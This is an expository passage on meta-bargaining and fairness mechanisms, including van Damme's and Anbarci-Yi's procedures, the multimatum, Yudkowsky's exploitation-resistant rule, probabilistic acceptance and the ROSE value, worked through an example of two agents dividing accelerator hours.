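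Suppose A proposes the Nash solution and claims 150 points, while B proposes Kalai-Smorodinsky and claims 62.5. Together, these claims would take 112.5 hours. The mechanism removes all payoffs above 150 for A and above 62.5 for B. The Nash division of (150, 50) is still available and still has the largest product, so A still claims 150. Kalai-Smorodinsky depends on each agent's best case, and B's has fallen from 100 points to 62.5. The solution now gives each agent 88.9% of its best case, so B lowers its claim to 55.6.

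| Round | A's claim (Nash) | B's claim (Kalai-Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 150 | 55.6 |
| 3 | 150 | 52.6 |
| 4 | 150 | 51.3 |
| 5 | 150 | 50.6 |

The gap roughly halves each time, and B's claim approaches 50. A gets 50 hours, exactly as it proposed.

The Nash solution ignores the lost options because it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, while every round lowers B's best case.

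The same fact makes the Nash solution the equilibrium proposal, meaning that if both agents propose it, neither can gain by switching. If A proposes it, A's claim stays at 150 and B can never get more than 50, which B can have immediately by proposing it too. If B proposes it, A likewise cannot get more than 150. Two agents that both propose Kalai-Smorodinsky are not in equilibrium. They agree at once on (112.5, 62.5), but A could switch to the Nash solution and end up with 150.

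Van Damme proved that if agents choose from a certain class of solutions, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every two-person bargaining problem. Solutions in this class are Pareto-efficient and scale-invariant, and they treat agents in identical positions alike. They are also *risk-sensitive*, which means that an agent does no worse when the other agent becomes more averse to risk. Nash had already shown that only his solution has the first three properties and also satisfies independence. For any other solution in the class, removing unchosen options must therefore change the outcome in some problems, and van Damme's mechanism works by removing options.

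The mechanism depends on restricting proposals to this class. Suppose A proposes the largest total and B proposes equal gains, neither of which belongs to the class because neither is scale-invariant. A claims 180 and B claims 75. Striking out higher payoffs removes neither agent's favourite division, and losing the other options doesn't change which division either criterion selects. The claims therefore never move, and the mechanism can't settle the dispute that began the running example. The class also has to exclude rules such as "give B everything it can use", under which B would claim 100 points forever. A designer who accepts arbitrary programs as proposals can't confirm by testing that a program has all four properties in every possible problem, so it is safer to publish a short menu of permitted solutions.

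Agents can also claim too little. Suppose A proposes Kalai-Smorodinsky and B proposes the Nash solution. A claims 112.5 points and B claims 50, and the accelerator can satisfy both with 12.5 hours to spare. The mechanism excludes any outcome above these claims, so those hours go unused. *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1999) points out that the mechanism is not always Pareto-efficient and proposes a modified version that reaches the same conclusions. The flaw is more serious for agents with sincere criteria than for selfish ones, since a selfish agent would rarely propose a solution that favours the other side.

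*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) presents a meta-bargaining game that also supports the Nash solution, but without needing to restrict which bargaining solutions players can propose. The game works for any number of players.

### Raising the disagreement point

*A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) changes the disagreement point instead of the list of options. In its Minimal Agreement Procedure, each agent secures the smaller of the two payoffs the proposals give it. These payoffs become the new disagreement point, and the agents' solutions then divide what is left.

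The table shows the procedure when A proposes the Nash solution and B proposes equal gains.

| Round | Nash proposal | Equal-gains proposal | New disagreement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (150, 50) | (75, 75) | (75, 50) |
| 2 | (112.5, 62.5) | (93.75, 68.75) | (93.75, 62.5) |
| 3 | (103.1, 65.6) | (98.4, 67.2) | (98.4, 65.6) |

After the first round, A is sure of 25 hours and B of 50, which leaves 25 in dispute. Each further round settles three-quarters of the hours still in dispute, so less than a tenth of an hour remains after five rounds. Both agents concede something, and A's share approaches 33.3 hours, with payoffs approaching (100, 66.7). A program can stop after a few rounds and split the remainder equally.

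The procedure works less well when A proposes the largest total. The proposals are then (180, 40) and (75, 75), so the new disagreement point is (75, 40). A's proposal stays at (180, 40), because the total doesn't depend on the disagreement point. B's proposal moves to (101.25, 66.25), which gives both sides an equal gain over (75, 40). The disagreement point therefore moves to (101.25, 40), then to (120.9, 40), and gradually approaches (180, 40). B never secures more than the 40 points that A offered at the start, and A ends up with all 60 hours it can use.

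The utilitarian division always gives B exactly the 40 points it has already secured, so it makes no difference here if we maximise the total only over deals that leave nobody worse off than no deal. That restriction seemed a simple way to fix the utilitarian criterion earlier.

As in van Damme's mechanism, an agent here concedes only if its criterion reacts to what the mechanism changes. The criterion that ignores lost options therefore prevails in van Damme's mechanism, and the one that ignores the disagreement point prevails here. Whether a criterion reacts is a poor test of whose view of fairness is better, and a designer should check this for each permitted criterion before using such a procedure.

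Agents can also exploit the procedure by proposing extreme rules. Suppose A honestly proposes the Nash solution, while B proposes to give A only a tenth of the hours still in dispute. In the first round, A secures 10 hours and B secures 50, and the remaining 40 hours go through the same steps. B ends up with 83.3 points instead of the 66.7 it would get by proposing equal gains. If A responds with an equally greedy rule, offering B a tenth of the disputed hours or whatever A cannot use, A gets 35 hours. The procedure also slows down, because each round after the first settles only a fifth of the disputed hours.

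If each agent demands its best case every time, the procedure stalls at the start. The proposals are (180, 40) and (0, 100), so A secures nothing and B secures 40, and repeating the step changes neither amount. Anbarci and Yi's result that the disagreement point improves at each stage and approaches the Pareto frontier therefore holds only if the proposals give both sides some gain.

*A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) analyses a related mechanism called *Unanimous-Concession*. As an example, it shows that the mechanism produces the Nash solution when the agents hold "dual egalitarian criteria". The usual such pair is equal gains and equal losses, where an agent's loss is how far what it gets falls short of its best case.

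Stepwise concession between two such criteria can lead to the Nash solution. Suppose A has no 60-hour limit, so its best case is 300 points and B's is 100. Equal gains gives (75, 75), and equal losses gives (225, 25), which leaves each agent 75 points short of its best case. If each agent secures the smaller of its two payoffs and they repeat the step from there, the secured payoffs rise from (75, 25) to (112.5, 37.5) and approach the Nash division, (150, 50). With the 60-hour limit restored, the same steps end with A getting 35 hours instead of the Nash division's 50. Whether concession reaches the Nash solution therefore depends on the shape of the feasible set and the exact procedure.

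### Disputes over claims

Agents that argue from entitlement often dispute how to cut back claims that exceed the amount available, as the creditors of a bankrupt firm do. Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, compare three step-by-step procedures for this problem. If A claims the 60 hours it can use and B claims all 100, the three standard rules divide the accelerator as follows:

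- *Equal awards* gives both agents the same amount, as long as nobody gets more than it claimed. A gets 50 hours, as under the Nash solution.
- The *proportional* rule gives each agent the same fraction of its claim. A gets 37.5 hours, as under Kalai-Smorodinsky.
- *Equal losses* makes both agents fall short of their claims by the same amount, as long as nobody gets less than nothing. Each loses 30 hours, so A gets 30.

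A therefore prefers equal awards, and B prefers equal losses. The procedures respond to this disagreement in different ways.

| Procedure | What happens after each disagreement | Hours to A |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing claims | each claim falls to the largest award that either proposal gives that agent | 50 |
| Proportional concessions | the agents receive half of what is left, in proportion to their claims | 37.5 |
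| Unanimous concessions | each agent receives the smaller award that the proposals give it | 30 |

In the first procedure, by the economist Youngsub Chun, A's claim falls to 50 hours and stays there, while B's falls to 70, then 60, then 55, and approaches 50. Under unanimous concessions, A immediately receives 30 hours and B receives 50. Equal awards would split the remaining 20 hours evenly, while equal losses would give them all to B. B therefore receives another 10 hours, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, while A gets nothing more. Proportional concessions allocates hours by the proportional rule until the agents agree, which never happens in this case.

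The same two proposals thus give A 50, 37.5 or 30 hours. Each procedure favours one rule, and a single agent can impose that rule on everyone by proposing it. The agent with the smallest claim has a reason to do so under diminishing claims, and the agent with the largest claim has a reason to do so under unanimous concessions. Herrero and colleagues conclude that choosing a procedure may amount to choosing a rule. An agent that agrees to "make step-by-step concessions" without running the steps first may therefore settle which rule applies without knowing it.

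### What an equilibrium can justify

Nearly any solution can be an equilibrium of some mechanism, although the title of van Damme's article calls the Nash solution "optimal". Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, found that van Damme's mechanism and one by Chun each leave only one solution as an equilibrium in every problem. After a small change to Chun's mechanism, that solution was equal gains. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, designed a mechanism in which two players may revise their claims or pursue them in a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It leads to the Nash solution when the players can't revise their claims, and to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when they can make any revision.

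Haake and Trockel (2007), in *On Maskin monotonicity of solution based social choice rules*, give a more general reason to be cautious, starting from J. V. Howard's objection to the Nash solution. Suppose two players can choose option S, which pays (1, 1), or option V, which pays (0, 2), and get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution selects S. If V's payoffs rise to (0.75, 2), the Nash solution selects V instead, because the product of its payoffs is now larger. Yet S is still the first player's favourite and the second player's second choice. Eric Maskin proved that a mechanism can reliably produce a rule's choices in equilibrium only if the rule keeps choosing an option that has not fallen in anybody's ranking, which the Nash solution fails to do here.

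Haake and Trockel avoid the problem by having the players choose between solutions instead of outcomes, as in meta-bargaining. One possible solution always selects S. Before V improves, this solution and the Nash solution give the second player the same payoff. Afterwards, the second player prefers the Nash solution, so the rankings now reflect the change. This answers Howard's objection to the Nash solution, but with three or more players the same method works for every Pareto-efficient solution, so it gives the Nash solution no advantage over the others.

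Vartiainen similarly reports that a complex enough multi-step mechanism can produce practically any bargaining solution. The equilibrium results therefore help predict what agents will do under a given mechanism, but they are weak evidence about which criterion is fair, since an agent that dislikes the Nash solution can ask for a mechanism that supports a different one.

### Averaging the proposals

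A simple compromise is to average the two proposals. If the average is not efficient, it becomes the new disagreement point and the agents propose again. Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *The Averaging Mechanism*, proved that under this mechanism each agent's single best strategy, whatever the other does, is to propose the solution that gives itself as much as possible and leaves the other agent with no more than its disagreement payoff.

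If both agents do this on the accelerator, A proposes (180, 0) and B proposes (0, 100), which average to (90, 50). From there, A can demand at most 150 points while leaving B its 50, and B can demand at most 70 while leaving A its 90. These proposals average to (120, 60), which is efficient and gives A 40 hours. Economists call this outcome the *discrete Raiffa solution*, and Naeve-Steinweg's result gives it a strategic justification.

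The next table shows A's hours when A is a utilitarian and B favours equal gains, depending on whether each proposes its own criterion or demands its maximum.

| | B proposes equal gains | B demands its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| A proposes the largest total | 42.5 | 30 |
| A demands its maximum | 54.5 | 40 |

Each agent does better by demanding its maximum, whatever the other proposes. If only one agent proposes its real criterion, it loses badly. If both exaggerate, though, A's share is only 2.5 hours lower than if both had been sincere. Assuming that everyone will exaggerate, a designer may therefore prefer to skip the proposals and compute the Raiffa solution directly. That would be quick, but the agents' criteria would no longer affect the division.

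### Sets of options instead of criteria

*Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) describes a procedure in which two agents take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose. An agent has to apply its criterion when choosing but never has to name it.

The mechanism first needs a *measure*, which assigns a size to every set of options. With the accelerator, the natural measure is the width of the range of hours a set covers, so the divisions that give A from 0 to 10 hours make up a sixth of the options. Agent 1 then proposes a set. Agent 2 either picks an option from it, which ends the game, or replies with another set that must be at least as large. In that case, Agent 1 has to pick from the new set.

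The size rule keeps the agents moderate. If Agent 1 makes a small first offer, Agent 2 can reply with a small set of only the options it likes. Agent 1 therefore has a reason to offer a large set, which gives Agent 2 something it can accept.

Suppose a utilitarian agent goes first and an equal-gains agent goes second. If the utilitarian offers only the divisions from 50 to 60 hours, the equal-gains agent can reply with those from 15 to 25. The utilitarian then has to settle for 25. A better offer includes everything from 0 to 20 hours and everything from 40 to 60, which together make up two-thirds of the options. The equal-gains agent cannot improve on 40 hours by rejecting this offer. Its reply would have to cover a range at least 40 hours wide, which must include some division that gives A 40 hours or more. It does best by accepting 40 hours, with payoffs of (120, 60). (The division that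 gives A 20 hours also leaves the worse-off agent with 60 points, but the better-off agent gets less.)

Echenique and Núñez call the result a *compromise solution*. They give each option a score for each agent, equal to the share of all options that the agent considers no better. A compromise solution is an option whose lower score is as high as possible. Here, the utilitarian and the equal-gains agent each consider 40 hours at least as good as two-thirds of the options. Echenique and Núñez prove that the game's equilibrium outcomes are exactly the compromise solutions if, for each of these solutions, each agent prefers some nearby option. In equilibrium, each agent must act sensibly at every step, including steps that the game doesn't reach. The outcome is still 40 hours when the equal-gains agent goes first.

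Their scores allow comparisons between agents without an exchange rate between A's points and B's, although the equal-gains agent still needs one to apply its own criterion. The designer doesn't have to learn either agent's ranking, but the agents have to predict each other's choices, so the guarantee is weaker for agents that have just met.

Echenique and Núñez also apply the method to two political parties that split a budget between a public good and each party's private spending. If one party gives the public good a weight of 1/2 and the other gives it a weight of 1/3, the formula assigns 83.3% of the budget to the public good, 1.9% to the first party's private spending and 14.8% to the second party's. The party that cares more about the public good gets less private money. Two agents that fund a shared data service could face the same choice, and an agent would then have a reason to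 hide how much its principal needs the service.

The most serious weakness is that the compromise depends on how the options are measured. Suppose both agents care only about their own hours. If the options are the divisions of all 100 hours, the compromise gives A 30 hours. If the options also include every division that leaves some hours idle, and the measure treats all pairs of shares equally, A gets 42. Counting the wasteful divisions changes the agents' scores even though nobody would choose them. The idle machine had the same effect on the averages in the previous section.

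Echenique and Núñez prove that any efficient option can become the compromise under a suitable measure, as long as the option is neither agent's favourite. They acknowledge that they have not solved the ethical problem of comparing different people's gains. Two agents that agree to use the multimatum still have to agree on the measure, and an agent that understands the mechanism will try to choose the measure.

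### Comparing the mechanisms

The next table gives A's hours when both agents sincerely follow their criteria. A holds the criterion named first, and the multimatum measures ranges of hours from 0 to 60.

| Criteria of A and B | Van Damme | Anbarci and Yi | Averaging | Multimatum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50 | 43.75 | 43.75 | 44.4 |
| Nash, equal gains | never settles | 33.3 | 37.5 | 40 |
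| Utilitarian, equal gains | never settles | 60 | 42.5 | 40 |

When the criteria are close, the mechanisms mostly give similar results, except that van Damme's gives the Nash agent everything it asked for. When the criteria are further apart, the choice of mechanism can matter as much as the choice of criterion. In the last row, changing the mechanism reallocates 20 hours.

They also differ in what a designer must provide and how long they take. The last column gives the number of rounds needed to come within a tenth of an hour of the final division.

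| Mechanism | Efficient | Best move for a selfish agent | What the mechanism needs to know | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Damme | not always | propose the Nash solution | payoffs, and that both solutions belong to the class | 8 for Nash against Kalai-Smorodinsky |
| Anbarci and Yi | in the limit | propose a greedier rule than its own | payoffs and disagreement point | 2 to 22 for the three pairs above, 26 for the two greedy agents |
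| Averaging | in all the examples | demand its maximum | payoffs and disagreement point | 1 to 3 in the examples |
| Multimatum | in equilibrium | choose by its own ranking | the options and their measure | 3 moves at most |

The multimatum is the best choice for two agents whose criteria are far apart, if they can agree on the measure beforehand. It ends after at most three moves and doesn't reward an agent for naming a criterion it does not hold. It is harder to recommend for agents that know little about each other, since the first agent needs to know which options the second would accept. Van Damme's mechanism, in Naeve-Steinweg's corrected form, suits agents that already accept scale invariance, but it would be simpler for them to apply the Nash solution directly, since that is the result they should expect from the mechanism.

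None of these mechanisms resolves a disagreement about the bargaining problem itself. Nalebuff (2019) recalls a negotiation with a partner 2,000 times the size of his side's business. The partner could buy ingredients so much more cheaply that a deal would save $5 million, which the two sides had to split. He notes that when two perspectives lead to different outcomes, each side will pick the one that favours it. He worries that even parties who accept the same axioms can reach different solutions when they frame the problem differently.

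### Should a sincere agent play the equilibrium?

The equilibrium results for van Damme's mechanism and for averaging assume that each agent wants the largest payoff for its own principal. An agent with a sincere criterion may want something else, so it should work out what its criterion is about before adopting the equilibrium strategy.

An agent whose criterion ranks allocations has a good reason to propose whatever leads to the best allocation by that ranking, even a rule it considers wrong. Suppose B cares only about equality, and A proposes the Nash solution under Anbarci and Yi's procedure. If B proposes equal gains, the payoffs are unequal (100, 66.7). If B instead proposes in every round to give A a sixth of the hours still in dispute, A secures 16.7 hours in the first round and B secures 50. A eventually receives 25 hours, and both agents get 75 points.

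In van Damme's mechanism, an agent loses less by being sincere when its criterion favours its own side. If B sincerely proposes Kalai-Smorodinsky against A's Nash proposal, it gets 50 points, the same as if it had proposed the Nash solution, and loses only a few rounds. When the criterion favours the other side, sincerity can leave resources unused, as it did when A proposed Kalai-Smorodinsky and 12.5 hours stayed idle. A would do better to propose the Nash solution, even by the standard of Kalai-Smorodinsky, because B gets 50 points either way while A gets 150 instead of 112.5.

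Some principals will object that it is dishonest to propose a rule one does not believe in. This objection is strong where the mechanism requires agents to state what they consider fair. It is much weaker if everybody understands a proposal as a move in a game with published rules, like an opening price in a market, which is not a statement of what something is worth. The designer should say whether a proposal is a statement of belief or a move in the game, and principals should tell their agents in advance whether they may submit a criterion they do not hold.

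An agent can play the equilibrium without changing its mind about fairness. If B favours equal gains, it can accept 50 hours for A under van Damme's mechanism and still think that 25 would have been right. B can better act on its view earlier, when the agents choose a mechanism. It can calculate that selfish play would give A 50 hours under van Damme's mechanism but only 40 under averaging, and argue for averaging. A will make the same calculation and argue for van Damme's mechanism, so the dispute is likely to return unless neither agent knows which role it will have.

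All this assumes that an agent will accept an allocation from a rule it did not choose. Birkeland (2011), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, models two people who follow different fairness principles. If both are strongly motivated by fairness and disagree about what a fair division is, they fail to reach an agreement. A meta-bargaining mechanism can offer such agents a compromise, but they may still prefer to leave the machine idle.

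## Accepting a deal without giving up one's criterion

An agent can accept a deal it considers unfair without adopting the other agent's rule. But other agents may learn how much unfairness it tolerates and demand exactly that much. An agent is *exploitable* if its willingness to compromise lets others gain by making more self-serving demands. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an agent can avoid this by accepting an unfair outcome only if the other side also does worse than it would under the outcome the agent considers fair.

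### Yudkowsky's rule

The original example is four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that can read each other's source code. In each round, both agents get 3 points if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Without a deal, they defect in every round and end up with 8 points each, when cooperating in every round would give them 12 each.

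Suppose the second agent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, as long as the first cooperates in all four. The payoffs would be (9, 14), which is efficient and gives the first agent 1 point more than no deal. But the first agent should refuse, because if it accepts, every agent that can read its code will make the same offer, and none will offer (12, 12).

Now suppose the second agent sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair and finds (12, 12) as objectionable as the first agent finds (9, 14). If the first agent accepts (11, 13), the second gets 13 points instead of the 12 it would get at the first agent's fair point. Its skewed idea of fairness has earned it a point, so other agents have a reason to claim the same idea. (Reaching (11, 13) would also take a side payment, because only full cooperation produces 24 points.)

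The agents could settle on (10, 11) instead. The second agent gets 11 points, which is less than 12, so it has gained nothing from its view of fairness. The first agent gets 10 points, less than the 11 the second agent considers fair for it, so the second agent hasn't rewarded a skewed claim either. Both agents consider the result unfair, but each gets more than 8 points.

Yudkowsky suggests that each agent prepare a list of outcomes that starts at its fair point and gets steadily worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The list should stop well short of the no-deal payoffs. He expects two such lists to meet somewhere in the middle unless one side's idea of fairness is "completely skewed".

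On the accelerator, two standard criteria are already too far apart for the agents to reach a deal this way. Suppose A favours the Nash solution, (150, 50), and B favours equal gains, (75, 75). In Yudkowsky's list, the other side loses 1 point for every 2 that the agent gives up. At that rate, A's list runs from (150, 50) down to (50, 0) and B's runs from (75, 75) down to (37.5, 0), so they never cross. A smaller penalty can make a deal possible. If the other side loses only a tenth of a point for each point the agent gives up, the lists meet at about (71.7, 42.2), with 34 hours idle.

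### Giving each side what the other thinks fair

In a comment on the proposal, Stuart Armstrong suggested a variant with no penalty, in which each side receives what the other considers fair for it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, the agents get (11, 12). On the accelerator, A gets the 75 points that B considers fair for A, which takes 25 hours, and B gets the 50 points that A considers fair for B, which takes 50 hours. The other 25 hours go unused. The idle time always equals the gap between the two proposals, so a utilitarian A and an equal-gains B would leave 35 hours idle.

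If neither agent may get more than the other thinks is fair for it, no other outcome is better for both than this deal. Neither agent can raise its own payoff by exaggerating in its report, because the report affects only the other agent's payoff.

Another commenter saw this as a flaw, since one side can also punish the other without losing any points. If B instead claims that A deserves only 45 points, A loses 30 and B still gets 50. A selfish B doesn't care which claim it makes, so a small error or a slight taste for harming others could decide it. The commenter called agents that break such ties by hurting the other side "pirates", after a puzzle about pirates dividing treasure. With the penalty of one tenth, the same claim would reduce A's payoff from 71.7 points to 40.4, but it would also reduce B's from 42.2 to 39.0.

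The same commenter accepted that the penalty could shrink towards zero between agents that fully understand each other's code. A penalty wastes value whenever both sides are sincere, and it is most useful when agents make mistakes or can't check each other.

Yudkowsky argues for a steeper penalty by considering the wider population of agents. Suppose some A-type agents are pushovers that will accept (75, 75), while the rest hold out for (150, 50). A selfish B can accept (150, 50) from everyone, or it can claim to believe in equal gains. Under Armstrong's variant, B gains 25 extra points from each pushover by making the claim and loses nothing with the others, so it benefits if there is even one pushover. With the penalty of one tenth, B gets only 42.2 points from each firm agent, so the claim benefits B only if more than about 24% of agents are pushovers. A designer should therefore keep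 a small penalty unless the agents can verify each other's code.

Agents will have an incentive to divide the idle hours afterwards. Anbarci and Yi's procedure does this by treating (75, 50) as a new disagreement point. Armstrong pointed out that such negotiations make blackmail possible again. They also reward exaggeration again, as that procedure does.

An agent therefore leaves the hours idle to avoid rewarding skewed claims. This makes sense only if other agents can observe or predict its behavior. If A and B meet once and nobody learns what they did, leaving 25 hours unused won't deter anyone from making skewed claims.

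### Accepting unfair offers at random

An agent can also reduce the other side's expected payoff by sometimes refusing a deal. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a standard experiment in which one player proposes how to split $10. If the other player accepts, they split it that way. Otherwise, both get nothing. On the textbook analysis, the responder should accept $1 because it is better than nothing, so the proposer should offer no more than that. A responder known to refuse anything below $5 will get $5 from a selfish proposer, but nothing from one who sincerely believes keeping $6 is fair.

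Yudkowsky's later solution is to accept unfair offers with a probability that leaves the proposer expecting slightly less than it would get from a fair offer. Suppose two agents are splitting $10 and the responder considers $5 fair. If it is offered $4, it accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 when the responder accepts, so it expects just under $5. The responder expects about $3.33, whereas it would get nothing by always refusing. It accepts $3 with a probability just under 5/7, and $1 with a probability just under 5/9. *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, which applies the rule to voters bargaining with a presidential candidate, widens the margin for worse offers so that greedier proposers expect less.

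In general, suppose the responder's fair point gives the other side a gain of *F* over no deal, and the offer gives it a larger gain of *D*. The responder should accept with a probability just under *F*/*D*. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal came close to this rule by suggesting that the first agent accept (11, 13) 80% of the time and otherwise fall back on (8, 8). The second agent would then expect 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 points, the same as at the first agent's fair point. With any probability below 80%, it would expect less from the skewed claim than from the fair point.

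Other formulas also discourage unfair offers, but less efficiently. In the discussion of Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), one commenter proposed accepting with probability equal to the share offered. The proposer still does best by offering half, but the responder accepts $4 only 40% of the time instead of 83%.

A responder that tries to get more than half can end up with less. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why the responder should not push the proposer to offer more than half by accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share it is offered. The proposer would then do best to offer two-thirds of the money, but the responder would accept only four times in nine, so it would expect $2.96 instead of the $5 it could have had.

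The next table compares the rules when A favours the Nash solution and B favours equal gains. For the random rules, it shows expected values and omits the small margin that makes unfair offers unprofitable.

| Rule | A's payoff | B's payoff | Idle hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist on their own division | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Yudkowsky's lists, penalty of one tenth | 71.7 | 42.2 | 33.9 |
| Armstrong's variant | 75 | 50 | 25 |
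| A proposes, B accepts half the time | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| B proposes, A accepts two-thirds of the time | 50 | 50 | 33.3 |

Refusing a single offer at random is wasteful because each refusal leaves both sides with nothing. The agents do better with a lottery that includes both proposals. If they use A's division with probability 1/4, B's with probability 1/2 and no deal with probability 1/4, they expect (75, 50), the same as under Armstrong's variant. Such a lottery also works for goods that can't be divided, like a single server.

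Random refusal works only if the responder obeys the draw. Once the responder has been offered $4, accepting always pays more than refusing, so other agents may expect the responder to ignore a draw that calls for refusal. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who faced this problem at an annual review. The employee told a manager in advance that the chance of staying would be 100% after a top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after a formal performance warning. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, which meant staying.

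The manager never saw the roll. The employee had offered to commit to a random seed beforehand using a hash, a fingerprint that would let the manager check the number later, but the manager thought this unnecessary. Agents from separate companies should insist on it. (One reader warned that in a job less used to thinking about probabilities, the whole exercise could have cost the employee people's trust.)

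Critics also correctly noted that a fixed threshold deters selfish proposers just as well as random acceptance does, and that random acceptance may tempt an optimistic proposer to gamble on a low offer. Random acceptance helps when the proposer is sincere, because it saves most of the deals that a fixed threshold would prevent. It does not stop a proposer from committing to an unfair offer before learning the responder's probabilities.

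### When the proposer can try again

The guarantee fails if the proposer can make several offers and the responder judges each one separately. Suppose the proposer first asks to keep $9 of the $10, then $8, $7, $6 and finally $5, stopping when the responder accepts. Each unfair offer is unprofitable by itself, but the proposer loses little from a refusal because it can make the next offer. On average, the proposer gets $8.33 and the responder gets $1.67.

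The problem remains even if the responder refuses every unfair offer after its first refusal. The proposer can ask for $9 and, if that fails, offer an even split, which the responder accepts as fair. This earns the proposer $7.22 on average. Samin suggests that the responder reject every early offer, explain its rule, and make its random draw only once, on the proposer's final offer.

That would work for software that can identify a final offer, but a commenter objected that proposers sometimes have honest reasons to return with a better offer. They may have tried their outside option and found it worse than expected, or learned something about the value of the goods. The responder often can't tell such a proposer from one exploiting the rule. A mechanism could allow a second draw only when both agents can verify the new information.

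A similar problem arises when agents that meet repeatedly must decide whether to revise their ideas of fairness. If an agent becomes more generous whenever others refuse its offers, they can get better offers by refusing. Samin therefore advises against revising a fair point when dealing with agents very unlike oneself. The commenter who raised the question worried that without revision, the rule could waste almost as much as never giving in, because real deals have many more dimensions than a $10 split. The accelerator example supports this worry, since two standard criteria leave at least a quarter of the hours idle. An agent can safely revise its view in response to evidence about costs and benefits, as long as it doesn't treat a refusal by itself as evidence.

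### Fair sets

A formal version of Yudkowsky's rule covers any number of players. Each player has a *fair set*, which contains the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. These may include outcomes in which it exploits others. The mechanism finds the outcomes in every player's fair set and chooses one that is Pareto-efficient among them.

Such outcomes might not exist. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one outcome that all the players consider fair if two conditions hold. First, whatever the others do, each player must have some action that brings the outcome into its fair set. Second, the actions that do this must form an unbroken range and change without sudden jumps as the others' actions change. On the accelerator, an agent can meet these conditions only if the mechanism lets it block some of the other agent's hours.

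In an example Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each player chooses a probability of cooperating. If each feels exploited whenever the other gets more, both consider an outcome fair only when they cooperate with equal probability. The best of these outcomes is full cooperation, which gives each player 1 point.

Now suppose each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. That would give it 1.1 points and the other player 0.8. For every point it falls short of 1.1, it requires the other to fall a tenth of a point short of 0.8. The best outcome that both accept has each cooperating with probability 23/30, or about 77%, for 0.77 points each. Because their demands are incompatible, each gets 0.23 points less than under full cooperation, but they still cooperate most of the time.

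In a third case, the first player again refuses to get less than the second, while the second cares only about its own cooperation. Every outcome in which the second player cooperates is then fair to both. The payoffs range from (1, 1), if the first player always cooperates, to (2, −1), if it never does. All these outcomes are efficient and the procedure picks one arbitrarily, so a player whose principles concern only its own conduct is poorly protected.

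One suggested remedy is to keep reapplying the players' fair sets to the remaining outcomes until nothing changes. But the existence proof depends on each player being able to rule out outcomes through its own actions, and players lose that ability once the choice is limited to efficient outcomes. The designer has to add a tie-breaking rule, which needs its own fairness criterion.

### A fair point that threats cannot easily move

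Yudkowsky's rule assumes each agent already has a fair point, and he leaves open how to choose one. Threats make this choice harder. Under the Nash solution, A could raise its share from 50 hours to 60 by threatening to jam a shared network. An agent that treats the Nash solution as fair therefore rewards threats, even if it never accepts a deal it considers unfair.

The problem is worse for the *CoCo value*, a solution for agents that can pay each other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* shows that it rests on a contest in which each side maximises its own payoff minus the other's. Suppose B's favourite job gives B 41 points and A nothing, while another job gives A 40 and B 30. Only B can choose the job, but A can pay B. The CoCo value starts by giving each agent 35 points, half of the largest total. B could secure a 41-point lead in the contest, so half of that lead is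 added to B's share and subtracted from A's, leaving B with 55.5 points and A with 14.5. If B gains the ability to destroy 100 of A's points, B's value rises to 105.5 and A's falls to −35.5.

The *ROSE value* ("random-order surplus extraction") is a proposed replacement. A random draw gives one agent the initiative. That agent chooses an action and pays the other just enough to respond in the way that produces the largest total. The other agent then proposes the best joint plan, guarantees the first agent what it would have made from its own plan, and keeps the rest. Each agent's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two possible draws. If *M* is the largest total and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the most that each agent could extract with the initiative, agent 1 gets ½*M* + ½(*S*₁ − *S*₂).

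In the two-job example, A can extract 29 points by giving B 11 points in exchange for the better job, and B can extract 41. The formula gives them exactly these amounts. B's button changes nothing, because neither agent can extract more by destroying points.

A related method, which picks the ROSE point, works when the agents cannot pay each other. On a straight frontier like the accelerator's, this point is halfway between the best outcome for each agent that leaves the other no worse off than no deal. Those outcomes are (180, 40) and (0, 100), so the ROSE point is (90, 70), which gives A 30 hours. On a curved frontier, it is a point where the frontier touches the middle of a tangent line that ends at each agent's highest possible payoff.

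If A now threatens to jam the network, neither agent's best outcome changes, and A still gets 30 hours. Under this approach, a disagreement point only limits how much the other side can demand, since an agent can walk away from anything worse. Some genuine outside offers therefore don't change the split either. If B has an outside offer worth 30 points, it doesn't help B, because A's best outcome already leaves B with 40. An offer worth 60 points lowers A's best outcome to 120 and A's share to 20 hours. A principal that thinks every outside offer should count will reject the ROSE value.

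The protection covers only unconditional harm, so an agent can still benefit by making every response except the one it wants harmful to the other side. The benefit of such a threat is proportional to what the threatening agent gains from that response, not to the damage it could do, so a worse threat does not automatically bring a larger benefit.

Some frontiers also have several ROSE points. Two agents that favour different points face another, smaller bargaining problem. The value's inventor suggests bargaining over these points in the same way, and repeating this until little is left to dispute. An obstinate agent could still hold up the whole deal over the small difference that remains.

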